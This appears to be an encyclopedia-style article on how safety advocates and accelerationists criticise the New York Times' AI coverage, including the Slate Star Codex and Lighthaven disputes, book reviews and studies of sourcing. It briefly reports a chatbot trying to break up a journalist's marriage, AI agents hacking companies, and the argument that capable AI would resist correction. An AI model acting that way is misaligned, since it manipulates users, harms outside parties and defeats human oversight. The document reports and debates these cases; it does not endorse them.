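# Criticism of the New York Times' AI coverage from safety advocates and accelerationists

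## The Times' AI coverage and its critics

The New York Times' coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn criticism from two opposed camps. Safety advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its development needs strong precautions, say the paper treats their argument as the belief of an odd subculture. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation, say the paper spreads alarm and is hostile to the people who build the technology. Another complaint is that the Times has a financial stake in a story its reporters cover, because in December 2023 it sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement.

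Loose wording makes the dispute harder to follow. Critics often write "the Times" when they mean a single columnist or outside contributor, and "hype" can mean two different faults.

### The camps

Safety advocates share a concern with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, but they vary a lot in how sure they are that this will happen. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is among the most certain. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). On PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd*, Soares said the publisher had wanted "will" in the subtitle, but he and Yudkowsky fought for "would" because they think people can still change course. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026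 while the company was pursuing a stock market listing.

Much of the early argument about AI risk came from the rationalists, a community that formed around the forum LessWrong and blogs such as Slate Star Codex. They argued that a system far more capable than people, pursuing goals its makers did not quite intend, would have reason to resist correction, and that nobody knows how to set its goals reliably. Newspaper readers who first encounter this argument as a custom of a Bay Area scene may well dismiss it without considering it, which is why rationalists care so much about how the Times describes them. They also have an older grievance over the paper's plan in 2020 to print the real name of Slate Star Codex's author.

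Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Many of its members rank AI among the most serious threats, and the movement is a large funder of AI safety work. Bad press has practical consequences for the movement. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had been bothered by critical stories in Politico, and that it hired experienced political communications staff and renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

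The foundation also helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms. Accelerationists believe this funding biases reporting, but the center says it never directs coverage. The host newsrooms Tani names include NBC News, Bloomberg, Time and The Verge but not The New York Times, so the criticism does not clearly apply to the Times.

The accelerationists' best-known text is the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted in October 2023. It argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that delaying it would therefore let people die. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* called this a potentially powerful argument but objected to Andreessen's list of "bad ideas", which put existential risk alongside "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".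 Many accelerationists call their movement "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a play on the name of the rival effective altruism movement.

Accelerationists call the other side "doomers", a loose and mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, used it for everyone from OpenAI's board members to Elon Musk. The article covered the board's sudden dismissal of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which accelerationists blamed on effective altruists. The investor David Sacks, later an adviser to President Trump, wanted the board replaced by founders and investors with "skin in the game".

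Accelerationists believe that if press coverage frightens the public, legislators will regulate AI. Safety advocates probably agree and want this to happen. The Times matters to both groups because of its reach, and it is open about wanting to affect policy. Its guide for would-be contributors, *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, lists the power to "influence policymakers" among the qualities of the best essays.

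### Who answers for which kind of article

In *Apocalypse Now?*, a Fox News column about media panic over AI, Kurtz (2025) presented the headline "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" as a warning from the New York Times and called the essay's author, Stephen Witt, a columnist. Witt (2025) was writing as an outsider. The Times labeled the piece "Opinion" and "Guest Essay" and noted that Witt had written a history of the chipmaker Nvidia. Kurtz's mistake is easy to make, but it shifts blame for the essay from Witt to the newspaper.

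Cade Metz writes news reports on AI for the Times. The Computer History Museum's *Cade Metz* describes him as a technology correspondent in the paper's San Francisco bureau who covers AI among other subjects. He was still covering AI in September 2026, when he appeared on the Times' video show "The Call" to discuss whether AI could kill all humans. News reports are not allowed to include personal opinion. NYU Journalism Projects quotes Byron Calame, a former public editor of the Times (an in-house critic who acted for readers), as writing that columns and reviews were "the only places in the news pages where personal opinion is permitted".

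Safety advocates accuse Metz of editorialising, or putting his own judgement into a report through wording or selection, in his articles on Slate Star Codex and on Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley. The newsroom's editors are responsible for such choices. An older edition of the paper's handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, gave department heads and ranking editors, above all the standards editor, the authority to interpret its ethics rules. The Times abolished the public editor's post in 2017, so no independent readers' representative now rules on whether a report editorialises.

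Investigations are news reports that take longer to produce, and they are subject to the same limit on opinion. Choosing a target is still a judgement, and accelerationists object to the choice of Sacks, whose investments the Times examined in 2025.

In a **news analysis**, a reporter interprets events but is not supposed to take a side. J-Source's *Blurred lines* records that Clark Hoyt, another former public editor, included analysis in a long list of news-page forms that "depart from the straightforward presentation of facts", along with columns, criticism and reporter's notebooks. Hoyt thought these forms risked blurring a line on which the paper's credibility depends.

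**Newsroom columns.** Kevin Roose was a technology columnist at the Times until September 2026. He had held the job since 2017, according to Roush (2026) in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*. Because a column is signed argument, Roose could tell readers in the first person why they should take the prospect of transformative AI seriously, which Metz could not do. But Roose worked for the newsroom, whose editors answered for what he published, and not for the Opinion section, which publishes columnists such as Ezra Klein.

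Editors at the Times choose who reviews a book, often someone from outside the paper, but the verdict is the reviewer's own and may be as harsh or as kind as the book deserves. Soares and Yudkowsky's book did not receive a warm review, while Roose's own book, *Futureproof*, did, and he quotes the review on his website.

Outside writers supply the Times' guest essays, which the Opinion section, under Kathleen Kingsbury, commissions and edits. The section publishes two dozen a week, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost Persuaded* (2026). Contributors must give a source for each factual assertion, and the section's fact-checkers review the essays. Press Gazette reports that the section has more than a dozen fact-checkers, the largest such team at the paper. The Times still tells contributors that they bear "the ultimate responsibility" for accuracy.

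Opinion pieces and news reports handle disputed claims differently. Columbia Journalism Review gives the example of an Opinion columnist who stated flatly that American policy keeps Lebanon's army weak. In a news report, the magazine says, an expert would probably have made that claim and a State Department official would have answered it. Similarly, a guest essayist can assert that AI may end the world, while a news reporter has to find someone who thinks so and, usually, someone who disagrees.

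The Times' Opinion section also produces podcasts. On one, Ross Douthat, a columnist there until the summer of 2026, introduced the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as "herald of the apocalypse" and then interviewed him at length. A safety advocate could fairly object to the introduction and still welcome the interview.

The weekly technology podcast *Hard Fork*, which Roose hosted with Casey Newton from October 2022, fits the scheme least well because it was full of the hosts' opinions and jokes but belonged to the newsroom. Roush (2026), in *NY Times hires editor for tech news show “Hard Fork”*, reproduced a memo in which the show's new editor reports to the deputy director of newsroom shows. Newton, who owns the newsletter Platformer, was never on the Times staff. After Altman used a live taping to needle both hosts about the paper's lawsuit, over which neither had any influence, Newton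 wrote in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* (June 2025) that he was an independent contractor who does not speak for the Times "on this or anything else". He also disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic.

Both hosts have since left. In *Leaving The Times*, published in June 2026, Roose explained that he and Newton wanted to build something they would own. He planned a final episode in August, but the show ran until 18 September. Roose is now a contributing writer at The Atlantic, and Newton still writes Platformer. Together they host *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly podcast made with NPR. Their current work is therefore not evidence of the Times' views on AI.

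These distinctions hardly excuse the Times for factual errors. The rules in The New York Times' *Ethical Journalism* (2024) are, according to its title, for "the News and Opinion Departments", and Opinion's editorial director told Columbia Journalism Review that he would draw no difference between the standards of the two. The distinctions matter a great deal for complaints about tone, since a guest essayist can't be faulted for editorialising. A complaint that the whole paper leans one way is harder to judge. Kingsbury says that news and Opinion "do not coordinate editorially", which is evidence against a party line, though editors can share assumptions without ever conferring.

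Readers get little help telling the forms apart. Opinion pieces have their own headline typeface, a cue that Columbia Journalism Review has called too subtle for a casual reader; a Times spokesperson replied that the paper labels them clearly. The cues can disappear outside the paper's own pages. In September 2026, RSS Parrot's *NYT > Technology*, an automated relay of the Times' technology headlines, carried the entry "Amodei, Anthropic's Leader, Exposed A.I.'s Dangers. It's Time to Act." Only the summary underneath showed that this was Roose's column. The next entry, in the same format, was a news report about Google's models hacking three companies, and further down was an episode of Klein's Opinion podcast.

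### Two meanings of hype, two of dismissal

Critics who accuse the Times of hype may mean that it exaggerates AI's dangers or its abilities. Those who accuse it of dismissiveness may likewise mean that it understates either one. Critics who use the same word are therefore often making different accusations, and one article can attract several of them. When Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, one reader could object that he had made the chatbot sound more dangerous than it was, and another that he had made it sound more intelligent.

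Accelerationists allege only the first kind of hype. They can hardly say that the press overrates the technology, since their whole case depends on what it will be able to do. Their views of AI's abilities are closer to those of safety advocates than either side likes to admit.

Sceptics of AI's ability, who belong to neither camp, complain about the second kind of hype. Newton and Roose name the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the linguist Emily Bender as examples, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), and place them at the opposite end of a spectrum from the accelerationists. That spectrum combines two separate questions. Soares has no obvious place on it, because he would agree with the accelerationists about how capable AI will become but about almost nothing else.

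Some sceptics accuse the press of exaggerating both AI's abilities and its dangers. Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press had spent weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Bode was criticising American corporate media in general. The Times' technology headlines from 3 to 19 September 2026 include a good deal about doomsday, but none claims that software has become aware. They also include OpenAI's announcement that it had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Problems, under a headline beginning "OpenAI Says", and reports of an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Neither obviously exaggerates AI's abilities.

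Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) links the two kinds. Seymour argues that AI insiders' warnings of extinction are advertising, with the implied message that a machine that could kill everybody must be worth enormous investment. On this view, a newspaper that reports the warnings passes on an advertisement. The argument has some force against executives with shares to sell, but much less against the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Metz's appearance on "The Call". In either case, a motive for issuing a warning does not show that the warning is false.

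Safety advocates mainly accuse the Times of dismissing the danger of AI. Many also worry that AI's abilities are being dismissed, and Newton makes this complaint about commentators in general. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) recalled the ridicule of the Bing article as an early case of people straining "to deny that anything important was happening".

| Fault alleged | About AI's danger | About AI's ability |
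|---|---|---|
| Hype | Accelerationists; Bode; Seymour in Jacobin | Sceptics of AI's ability, Bode among them |
| Dismissal | Safety advocates, including many rationalists and effective altruists | Newton; many safety advocates |

### Sequence of events

- **June 2020:** Scott Alexander takes Slate Star Codex offline over Metz's plan to print his real name.
- **February 2021:** The Times publishes Metz's article on the blog.
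- **October 2022:** Hard Fork begins, a few weeks before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** Roose publishes his conversation with the Bing chatbot.
- **October 2023:** Andreessen posts the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board fires Altman, who returns within days.
- **December 2023:** The Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft.
- **June 2025:** Altman raises the lawsuit on stage with Roose and Newton.
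- **August 2025:** The Times publishes Metz's article on Lighthaven.
- **October 2025:** Opinion publishes Witt's guest essay.
- **November 2025:** The Times publishes its investigation of Sacks.
- **June 2026:** Roose announces that he is leaving the paper.
- **12 September 2026:** The Times reports Amodei's call for a slowdown.
- **18 September 2026:** Hard Fork's last episode appears.
- **October 2026:** Roose and Newton launch *Machine Gods*.
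- **December 2026:** The magazine feature Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026) examines the mutual distrust between journalists and the technology industry's own media.

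## The complaint that the Times reports AI risk as a kind of religion

Safety advocates complain that Times reporters describe the people who worry about AI, down to their living arrangements and holiday songs, but leave out their reasons for worrying. The advocates mostly don't mind that the reporters disagree with them. The strongest version of the complaint holds even if AI isn't dangerous, because readers would still need to see the rationalists' argument to see where it fails.

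### Slate Star Codex

The quarrel began with an article in which AI was a side issue. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, is a psychiatrist whose surname is Siskind, and he wanted to keep the blog separate from his work with patients. When he learned in June 2020 that the Times intended to print his surname, he deleted the blog, and about 8,000 people signed a petition asking the paper to respect his wishes. Siskind then left his clinic, started his own practice and resumed blogging under his real name, a few weeks before the Times published Cade Metz's article in February 2021.

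Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, accused the Times of inconsistency because it had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. He acknowledged that anyone could already find the blogger's name through Google. That supports the Times's defense a little, but a patient who searched for the surname would have been much more likely to find the blog after a Times article about it.

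The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had spent many hours answering Metz's questions and had urged others to talk to him. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) found no false statements in the published article but objected at length to its wording and omissions. For instance, Metz put scare quotes around "Bayesian reasoning", a standard way of revising a probability as evidence comes in. He also called Eliezer Yudkowsky a "self-described" AI researcher without mentioning that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety.

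The article's most important omission is that many rationalists took covid seriously in early 2020, well before most officials and journalists did. According to Aaronson, Metz had said in June that this was part of why he wanted to write about them. Readers deciding whether to listen to the group's warnings about AI would surely want to know how it had responded to covid.

Both Aaronson and Soave objected to a passage on Charles Murray, the co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Siskind had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and in the next sentence gave Murray's view that Black people are genetically less intelligent. Siskind had agreed with Murray about poverty and a basic income. Each of Metz's sentences can perhaps be defended, but together they mislead. Aaronson may even have been too generous about the facts. Metz wrote that a memo by the Google employee James Damore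 blamed the shortage of women in technical jobs on biology and "not anything else", but Soave pointed out that Damore had used phrases like "may in part explain".

Some of Aaronson's points are weaker. His question about why Metz had to call the rationalists' way of thinking "cold" seems minor, and Metz did quote a regular commenter on how civil and varied the blog's discussions were. Metz evidently wasn't persuaded about "cold", since he repeated the phrase "cold and careful thought" when he wrote about the rationalists in 2025.

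### "An argument based on faith"

That later article, The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), is about Lighthaven and makes the religious comparison throughout. Metz twice called the campus a temple. He likened a weekly reading group to Bible study and described the essays it reads, Yudkowsky's *Sequences*, as part "mystic journey". He sought comment from a Franciscan sister who teaches theology and from Greg Epstein, a chaplain at Harvard, who asked how much more "cult-y" the movement would have to be to count as a cult.

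The piece also contains solid reporting. Metz reported that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, that Lighthaven cost $16.5 million, and that a summer programme there can lead to jobs at AI companies. He had limited access, because the head of the company that runs the campus refused him a tour.

But Metz did not explain why anyone thinks AI might destroy humanity. The one argument about AI's behaviour that he spelled out was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful AI punishes everybody who failed to help create it. That is a strange choice for newspaper readers new to the subject. He brought it up because Elon Musk met the singer Grimes through a joke about it.

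Zack M. Davis, a rationalist blogger who has also written critically about the community, put his objections to Metz in person eight days later and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025). He first asked why Metz had used "near-religious" in the clause "Whether they are right or wrong in their near-religious concerns about A.I." Metz replied that people in the community use the same language, and stronger. He had some evidence, which he brought up in the same conversation. In a 2005 diary entry, Davis himself had compared dreams of a technological utopia to religious stories of salvation, "except more plausable". But a reporter can quote a member's description without adopting it as his own. Davis has the stronger argument here, if only because the sentence would lose no information without the word.

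Metz was blunter in the audio commentary that accompanied the article. He said many in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon, with "no hard evidence that will happen", and called this "an argument based on faith". Davis objected that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith. Someone who makes an uncertain argument gives reasons, which others can examine and find weak.

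Davis tried again in an email, which he published in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of sun on ten different days, it should be sunny on about seven of them, and anyone can check whether it was. Rationalists think people can also put probabilities on things that have never happened, including AI catastrophe. This is harder than Davis made it sound, because nobody can check forecasts of extinction this way. The best available check is the forecaster's record on other questions.

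Metz answered that nobody knows how to build human-level AI, even though people predict it within a year or two. He said that lay readers don't realise this and that his job is to tell them in plain language. He was right that readers should hear it. Not knowing how to build it is a reason to think the forecast is weak, but it doesn't show that the forecast rests on faith. Davis pointed out that doubting anyone will work it out soon is also a forecast. Metz seemed to sense the difficulty. When Davis contrasted an argument with a "leap of faith", Metz replied "I didn't say that", although he had used those words a few exchanges earlier.

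Davis also offered some evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a human and then sees whether a model can complete it. It had found that the length of task models could manage was doubling about every seven months. At that rate the length more than triples in a year and grows about 35-fold in three. Metz gave three replies:

- The same lab had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. This was a fair point, since success on test tasks may not carry over to real work.
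- Trend lines sometimes slow or stop. This is true of every trend, and a good reason for caution about this one.
- The trend lines are "logarithmic", not exponential. This is wrong for METR's measurements, because anything that doubles at a fixed interval is growing exponentially. Metz may have been thinking of the way models improve more slowly as developers add computing power. Davis let it pass.

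Metz answered data with data here, which people don't usually do when they think a claim rests on faith. He could also have found rationalists who agreed with him. In the email, Davis recalled that Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, thought METR's measurements were probably bogus, and that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects today's kind of language model to hit a plateau. The Lighthaven article gives readers no sign that rationalists disagree about this.

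METR's work bears on how capable AI will become. To argue that it could be dangerous, Davis cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who has put the existential threat at more than 50%. Hinton clearly didn't get this view from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the Yudkowsky novel that drew many people into the movement. Metz said that he had pushed back on Hinton's claims at the time, and that many of Hinton's own students disagree with him. Davis readily accepted that this disagreement was part of the story, but neither Hinton nor the dissenting students appear in the Lighthaven article.

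Metz's claim that the rationalists have driven a lot of what is happening in AI is much better supported. Commenters on the interview gave him some credit for this. One argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe something to an internet ideology hardly anyone has heard of, the public deserves to know. Another agreed, but complained that Metz doesn't treat whether the ideology is true as part of the story.

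In his email, Davis also questions whether religion explains Yudkowsky's influence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil promised immortality and superintelligence well before Metz wrote about Lighthaven. He fits the religious template better than Yudkowsky, yet never acquired the same kind of following. Davis thinks the difference is that Yudkowsky's philosophy made sense to people who already knew science and technology. This is a good argument, though Metz could answer that Yudkowsky's followers also had weekly readings, group houses and a solstice service, and that churches grow in much the same way. Metz's actual reply was friendly and brief. He wrote that Davis had explained his position well and that there were other positions "worth representing, too".

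One commenter suggested that "near-religious" sounds worse to rationalists, many of whom look down on religion, than to ordinary Times readers, many of whom practise one. To those readers, it might just mean that a concern is morally demanding and about the end of the world. The commenter thought this made the phrase ideal for needling rationalists while looking even-handed. The few reactions available don't support the innocent reading. According to a lay reader's summary, posted under the article's own title, *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), Metz describes a "cult-like group". A hostile newsletter, The Nerd Reich, headed its item *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. The local news site SFist (2025), however, thought the article too kind. It complained that Metz had left out the Zizians, a violent group that came out of the rationalist scene, but conceded that the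 Times had covered them thoroughly a month before.

The comparison also fits far more people than those worried about AI. Epstein applies it to the tech world in general in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), sees "doomers" and accelerationists as rival wings of one futuristic faith. Metz has since applied the comparison to the people building AI. In May 2026 he reported that people at the centre of the industry were dismissing Pope Leo's warnings about AI. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes a passage in which the founder of a San Francisco "hacker house" describes a generation of scientists who gave up traditional religion for technology. Metz's later use of the comparison is more even-handed than the Lighthaven article. But if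 optimists and pessimists are equally religious, readers can't use the label to decide between them.

### A Scientology manual and some weird people

Later in August 2025 the Times reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, says the Times "likened it to Scientology". According to the extract in Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer, novelist and essayist Stephen Marche, wrote that the book "reads like a Scientology manual" and is full of "weird, unhelpful parables". He said following it was like being stuck in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms. The comparison was with the book's writing, though few readers will have taken it as a remark about style alone.

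Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, called the review "highly unkind, also inaccurate". One inaccuracy is Marche's complaint that the book never defines its terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, though he allowed that a critic may think the definitions poor.

The unkindness is weaker evidence against the Times, because people much closer to the authors also disliked the book. Transformer's *Book Review* agreed with the warning but found the book "such a chore to read". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the effective altruist magazine Asterisk, thought it less coherent than the authors' earlier work. Safety advocates don't insist on praise, either. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz welcomed a review by Gary Marcus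 that called the book deeply flawed. Marcus took its premises to be that superintelligence is coming, that it will try to eliminate humans, and that nothing can stop it except not building it, and he said which of these he doubted. Mowshowitz thought Marcus had misstated the second, since the authors expect an AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious, but he asked for more reviews like it.

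The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* took the strictest position. The reviewer wrote that when a book claims current corporate plans will kill everybody, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. That standard is too strict for a newspaper's book pages, which exist partly to tell people whether a book is worth reading. But readers can reasonably want the joke about mushrooms to come after a paragraph on the book's argument.

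The latest complaint of this kind is about a guest essay from September 2026, "How Scared Should We Be of A.I. Right Now?", by a computer science professor at Georgetown University. The professor asked why the heads of AI companies talk so calmly about the dangers of their own products, and concluded that "They're weirder than we realize." The essay traces their outlook to Yudkowsky and the rationalists, touching on group houses, polyamory and psychedelics. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stereotyping EA's as "weird"* objected that the essay did not try to engage with the facts or the arguments, and added, "We think our arguments are better, but they're not playing by the same rules." One commenter replied that effective altruists are, on average, weird, and another thought the quoted jabs "warranted and true".

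In the version of the essay in Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction?* (2026), the professor argues by comparing AI leaders who have rationalist ties with those who don't, and finds that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the Chinese companies are much less alarmed. If the danger were plain from the technology, presumably they would see it too. But people who took powerful AI seriously twenty years ago were likely both to join the rationalists and to go into AI, so alarm and rationalist ties would go together even if the alarm were justified. Huang also has a financial interest in playing down the danger, because Nvidia sells AI chips. And Hinton is very alarmed but has no obvious ties to the rationalists.

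The professor quoted Metz's account, in the Lighthaven article, of how OpenAI's board came to remove Sam Altman. News and Opinion may not coordinate, but the professor used Metz's reporting on the rationalists as evidence in an essay arguing that their warnings "should anger us".

A better defence of writing about the people who warn about AI risk comes from outside the Times. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September. Coxon wrote in a farewell note that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and denied that this was a marketing ploy. Duncan argues that the rationalists' history, which he says includes abusive experiments and race science, matters because their alumni are now asking the public to trust them. This seems right, because most readers can't assess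 a technical argument and have to decide whom to believe, which makes the record of the people making it relevant. But that record has to include what they got right, including on covid.

### Coverage that took the warnings seriously

The complaint is false as a description of everything the Times has printed. Metz himself broke the story of Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, under the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". Even Davis called it a nice article. The warning came from a famous scientist who had left his job to speak, and readers could understand it without any religious framing.

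The Opinion section has gone further. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half its engineers had given it a 10% chance of crashing, then cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 experts. Witt's guest essay on the prompt that could end the world began with Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited researcher alive, who had told Witt he was losing sleep over AI.

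Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for the Times in September 2025, a few weeks after Metz had likened Yudkowsky's essays to scripture. Mowshowitz found the profile a bit dull, a basic recitation of mostly accurate facts, but added that "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith" was great by the standard of Times profiles. The praise was faint, but it shows that a Times journalist could write about Yudkowsky in a way his allies accepted.

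Metz's phrase "no hard evidence" is harder to defend now than when he wrote it. AI's abilities have advanced greatly since August 2025, and models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The belief that this is dangerous is no longer confined to one campus, if it ever was. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

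None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The people who signed could all be making the same mistake, and some critics are sure they are. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligent AI. Greater ability is also only the first step in the safety advocates' argument. The other steps, about what a much more capable system would try to do and whether people could still correct it, remain in dispute.

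## The complaint that the Times spreads alarm and attacks the industry

Accelerationists often treat alarm and hostility as a single complaint about the Times, but an article can spread alarm without attacking the industry, or the reverse. Kevin Roose unsettled many readers with his account of his conversation with the Bing chatbot, but he accused nobody of wrongdoing. When the Times investigated David Sacks, it accused him of benefiting from his office, but the article had little to do with whether AI is dangerous.

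### Fear and readership

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied technology coverage for two decades, makes the most detailed case that AI coverage spreads fear. She calls for "AI realism" and thinks the promises of utopia are inflated too, so she isn't quite an accelerationist. But she shares the accelerationists' view of safety advocates, who she says try to stop the builders' work "by any means necessary".

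In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that editors favour frightening stories because people read them. Her example from the Times is Roose's February 2023 article about Bing's chatbot, which tried to break up his marriage. The article ran on the front page under the headline "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called it "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". She also cites a Guardian journalist who said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gave her another reason for the negative coverage, that congratulating a company on its AI holds nobody to account.

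The Guardian comparison is probably her best evidence, because the two pieces covered such similar subjects. One of the world's largest companies had released a chatbot that professed love to a journalist, and people would have wanted to read about that whatever the headline, so the Bing article's huge readership doesn't show that it misled anyone.

The article also doesn't fit her main remedy. She wants reporters who cover a warning about AI to ask who is giving it, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. Nobody was giving a warning here, because Roose was describing his own conversation with a chatbot. Her advice against writing as if AI had feelings and motives fits much better, since the phrase "drew me in" does make the chatbot sound like a person.

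### Who pays for the warnings

Weiss-Blatt complains that journalists quote predictions of catastrophe but rarely mention the rationalists and effective altruists behind them, or their funders. She names Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, and holds them responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, she points out, so it is out of date to describe it as a small nonprofit.

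Weiss-Blatt's request is reasonable. Cade Metz did roughly what she wants in his 2025 article on Lighthaven, and rationalists attacked him for it, but mostly because he described their network and left out their argument. Weiss-Blatt seems content to leave it out. After mentioning Eliezer Yudkowsky's speculation that an AI told to make diamonds might use the atoms in our bodies, she wrote that such scenarios are full of holes but that "the validity of the claims hardly matters". Their validity matters a good deal to readers deciding whether to be frightened, and a newspaper article has room to cover both the funders and the argument.

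Accelerationists have asked the same question about journalists' own pay. The dispute over the Tarbell Center, which funds reporters in newsrooms, escalated in autumn 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that it featured one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute. NBC then added a disclosure, which it should have included from the start, but OpenAI's complaint was about who had funded the reporting, not its content.

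Tani credited the fellows with real scoops, including some that were positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate to take on journalists paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of their work. He does not name the Times among the hosts, so the episode shows only what accelerationists suspect about the press in general.

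### What researchers have counted

Safety advocates seem to make up a small share of the people the Times quotes on AI, which is some evidence against the claim that they have captured its coverage. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024. She counted the people quoted and mentioned, then read the passages on people from outside the industry to see how reporters treated them. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology, and the other 33% came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. Her full report, *Selective Perspectives*, found that 6% of the people quoted came from civil society organisations, which presumably include most safety nonprofits.

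Barakat's complaint is nearly the reverse of the accelerationists'. She thinks the industry's priorities shape the coverage, and that reporters call industry insiders "experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Some of her other points seem minor. She objects that "chatbot" appeared 180 times and the terms for the underlying technology fewer than 20, but newspaper readers know what a chatbot is.

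Her article also gives percentages without the number of articles in the sample, which was evidently broad, since one of her examples is a report on the dismissal of X's lawsuit against an anti-hate group. Reporters quote the companies they investigate, if only to print a denial. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the two individuals who came up most, have both warned about AI's dangers, so a newspaper could quote mostly industry sources and still alarm its readers. The count is decent evidence that safety nonprofits didn't dominate the Times' sourcing in early 2024, but it doesn't measure the tone of the coverage.

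On tone there is less that concerns the Times alone. Fast and Horvitz, who in 2017 published a study of thirty years of the paper's AI coverage, found it optimistic overall, with growing concern in the later years. That was well before ChatGPT. The wider studies cover several newspapers:

- **Three newspapers, June 2020 to September 2023.** Researchers at Manchester and Groningen examined the Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found the reporting more nuanced and critical than people had assumed. Critical reporting need not be alarmist.
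- **British headlines, early 2023.** Weiss-Blatt cites an analysis in which only 13% of headlines were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This doesn't mean that the other 87% were frightening, because a headline about a product launch may be neither.
- **Headlines in ten newspapers, before and after ChatGPT.** For *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), researchers at the University of Málaga built an index of "AI anxiety" and applied it to 1,682 headlines, some of them from the Times. The index is meant to pick up portrayals of AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans.
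- **Three American newspapers, a single year.** Vicsek and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles from the Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They asked whether the reporting showed positive hype or disappointment, and neither of those is fear.

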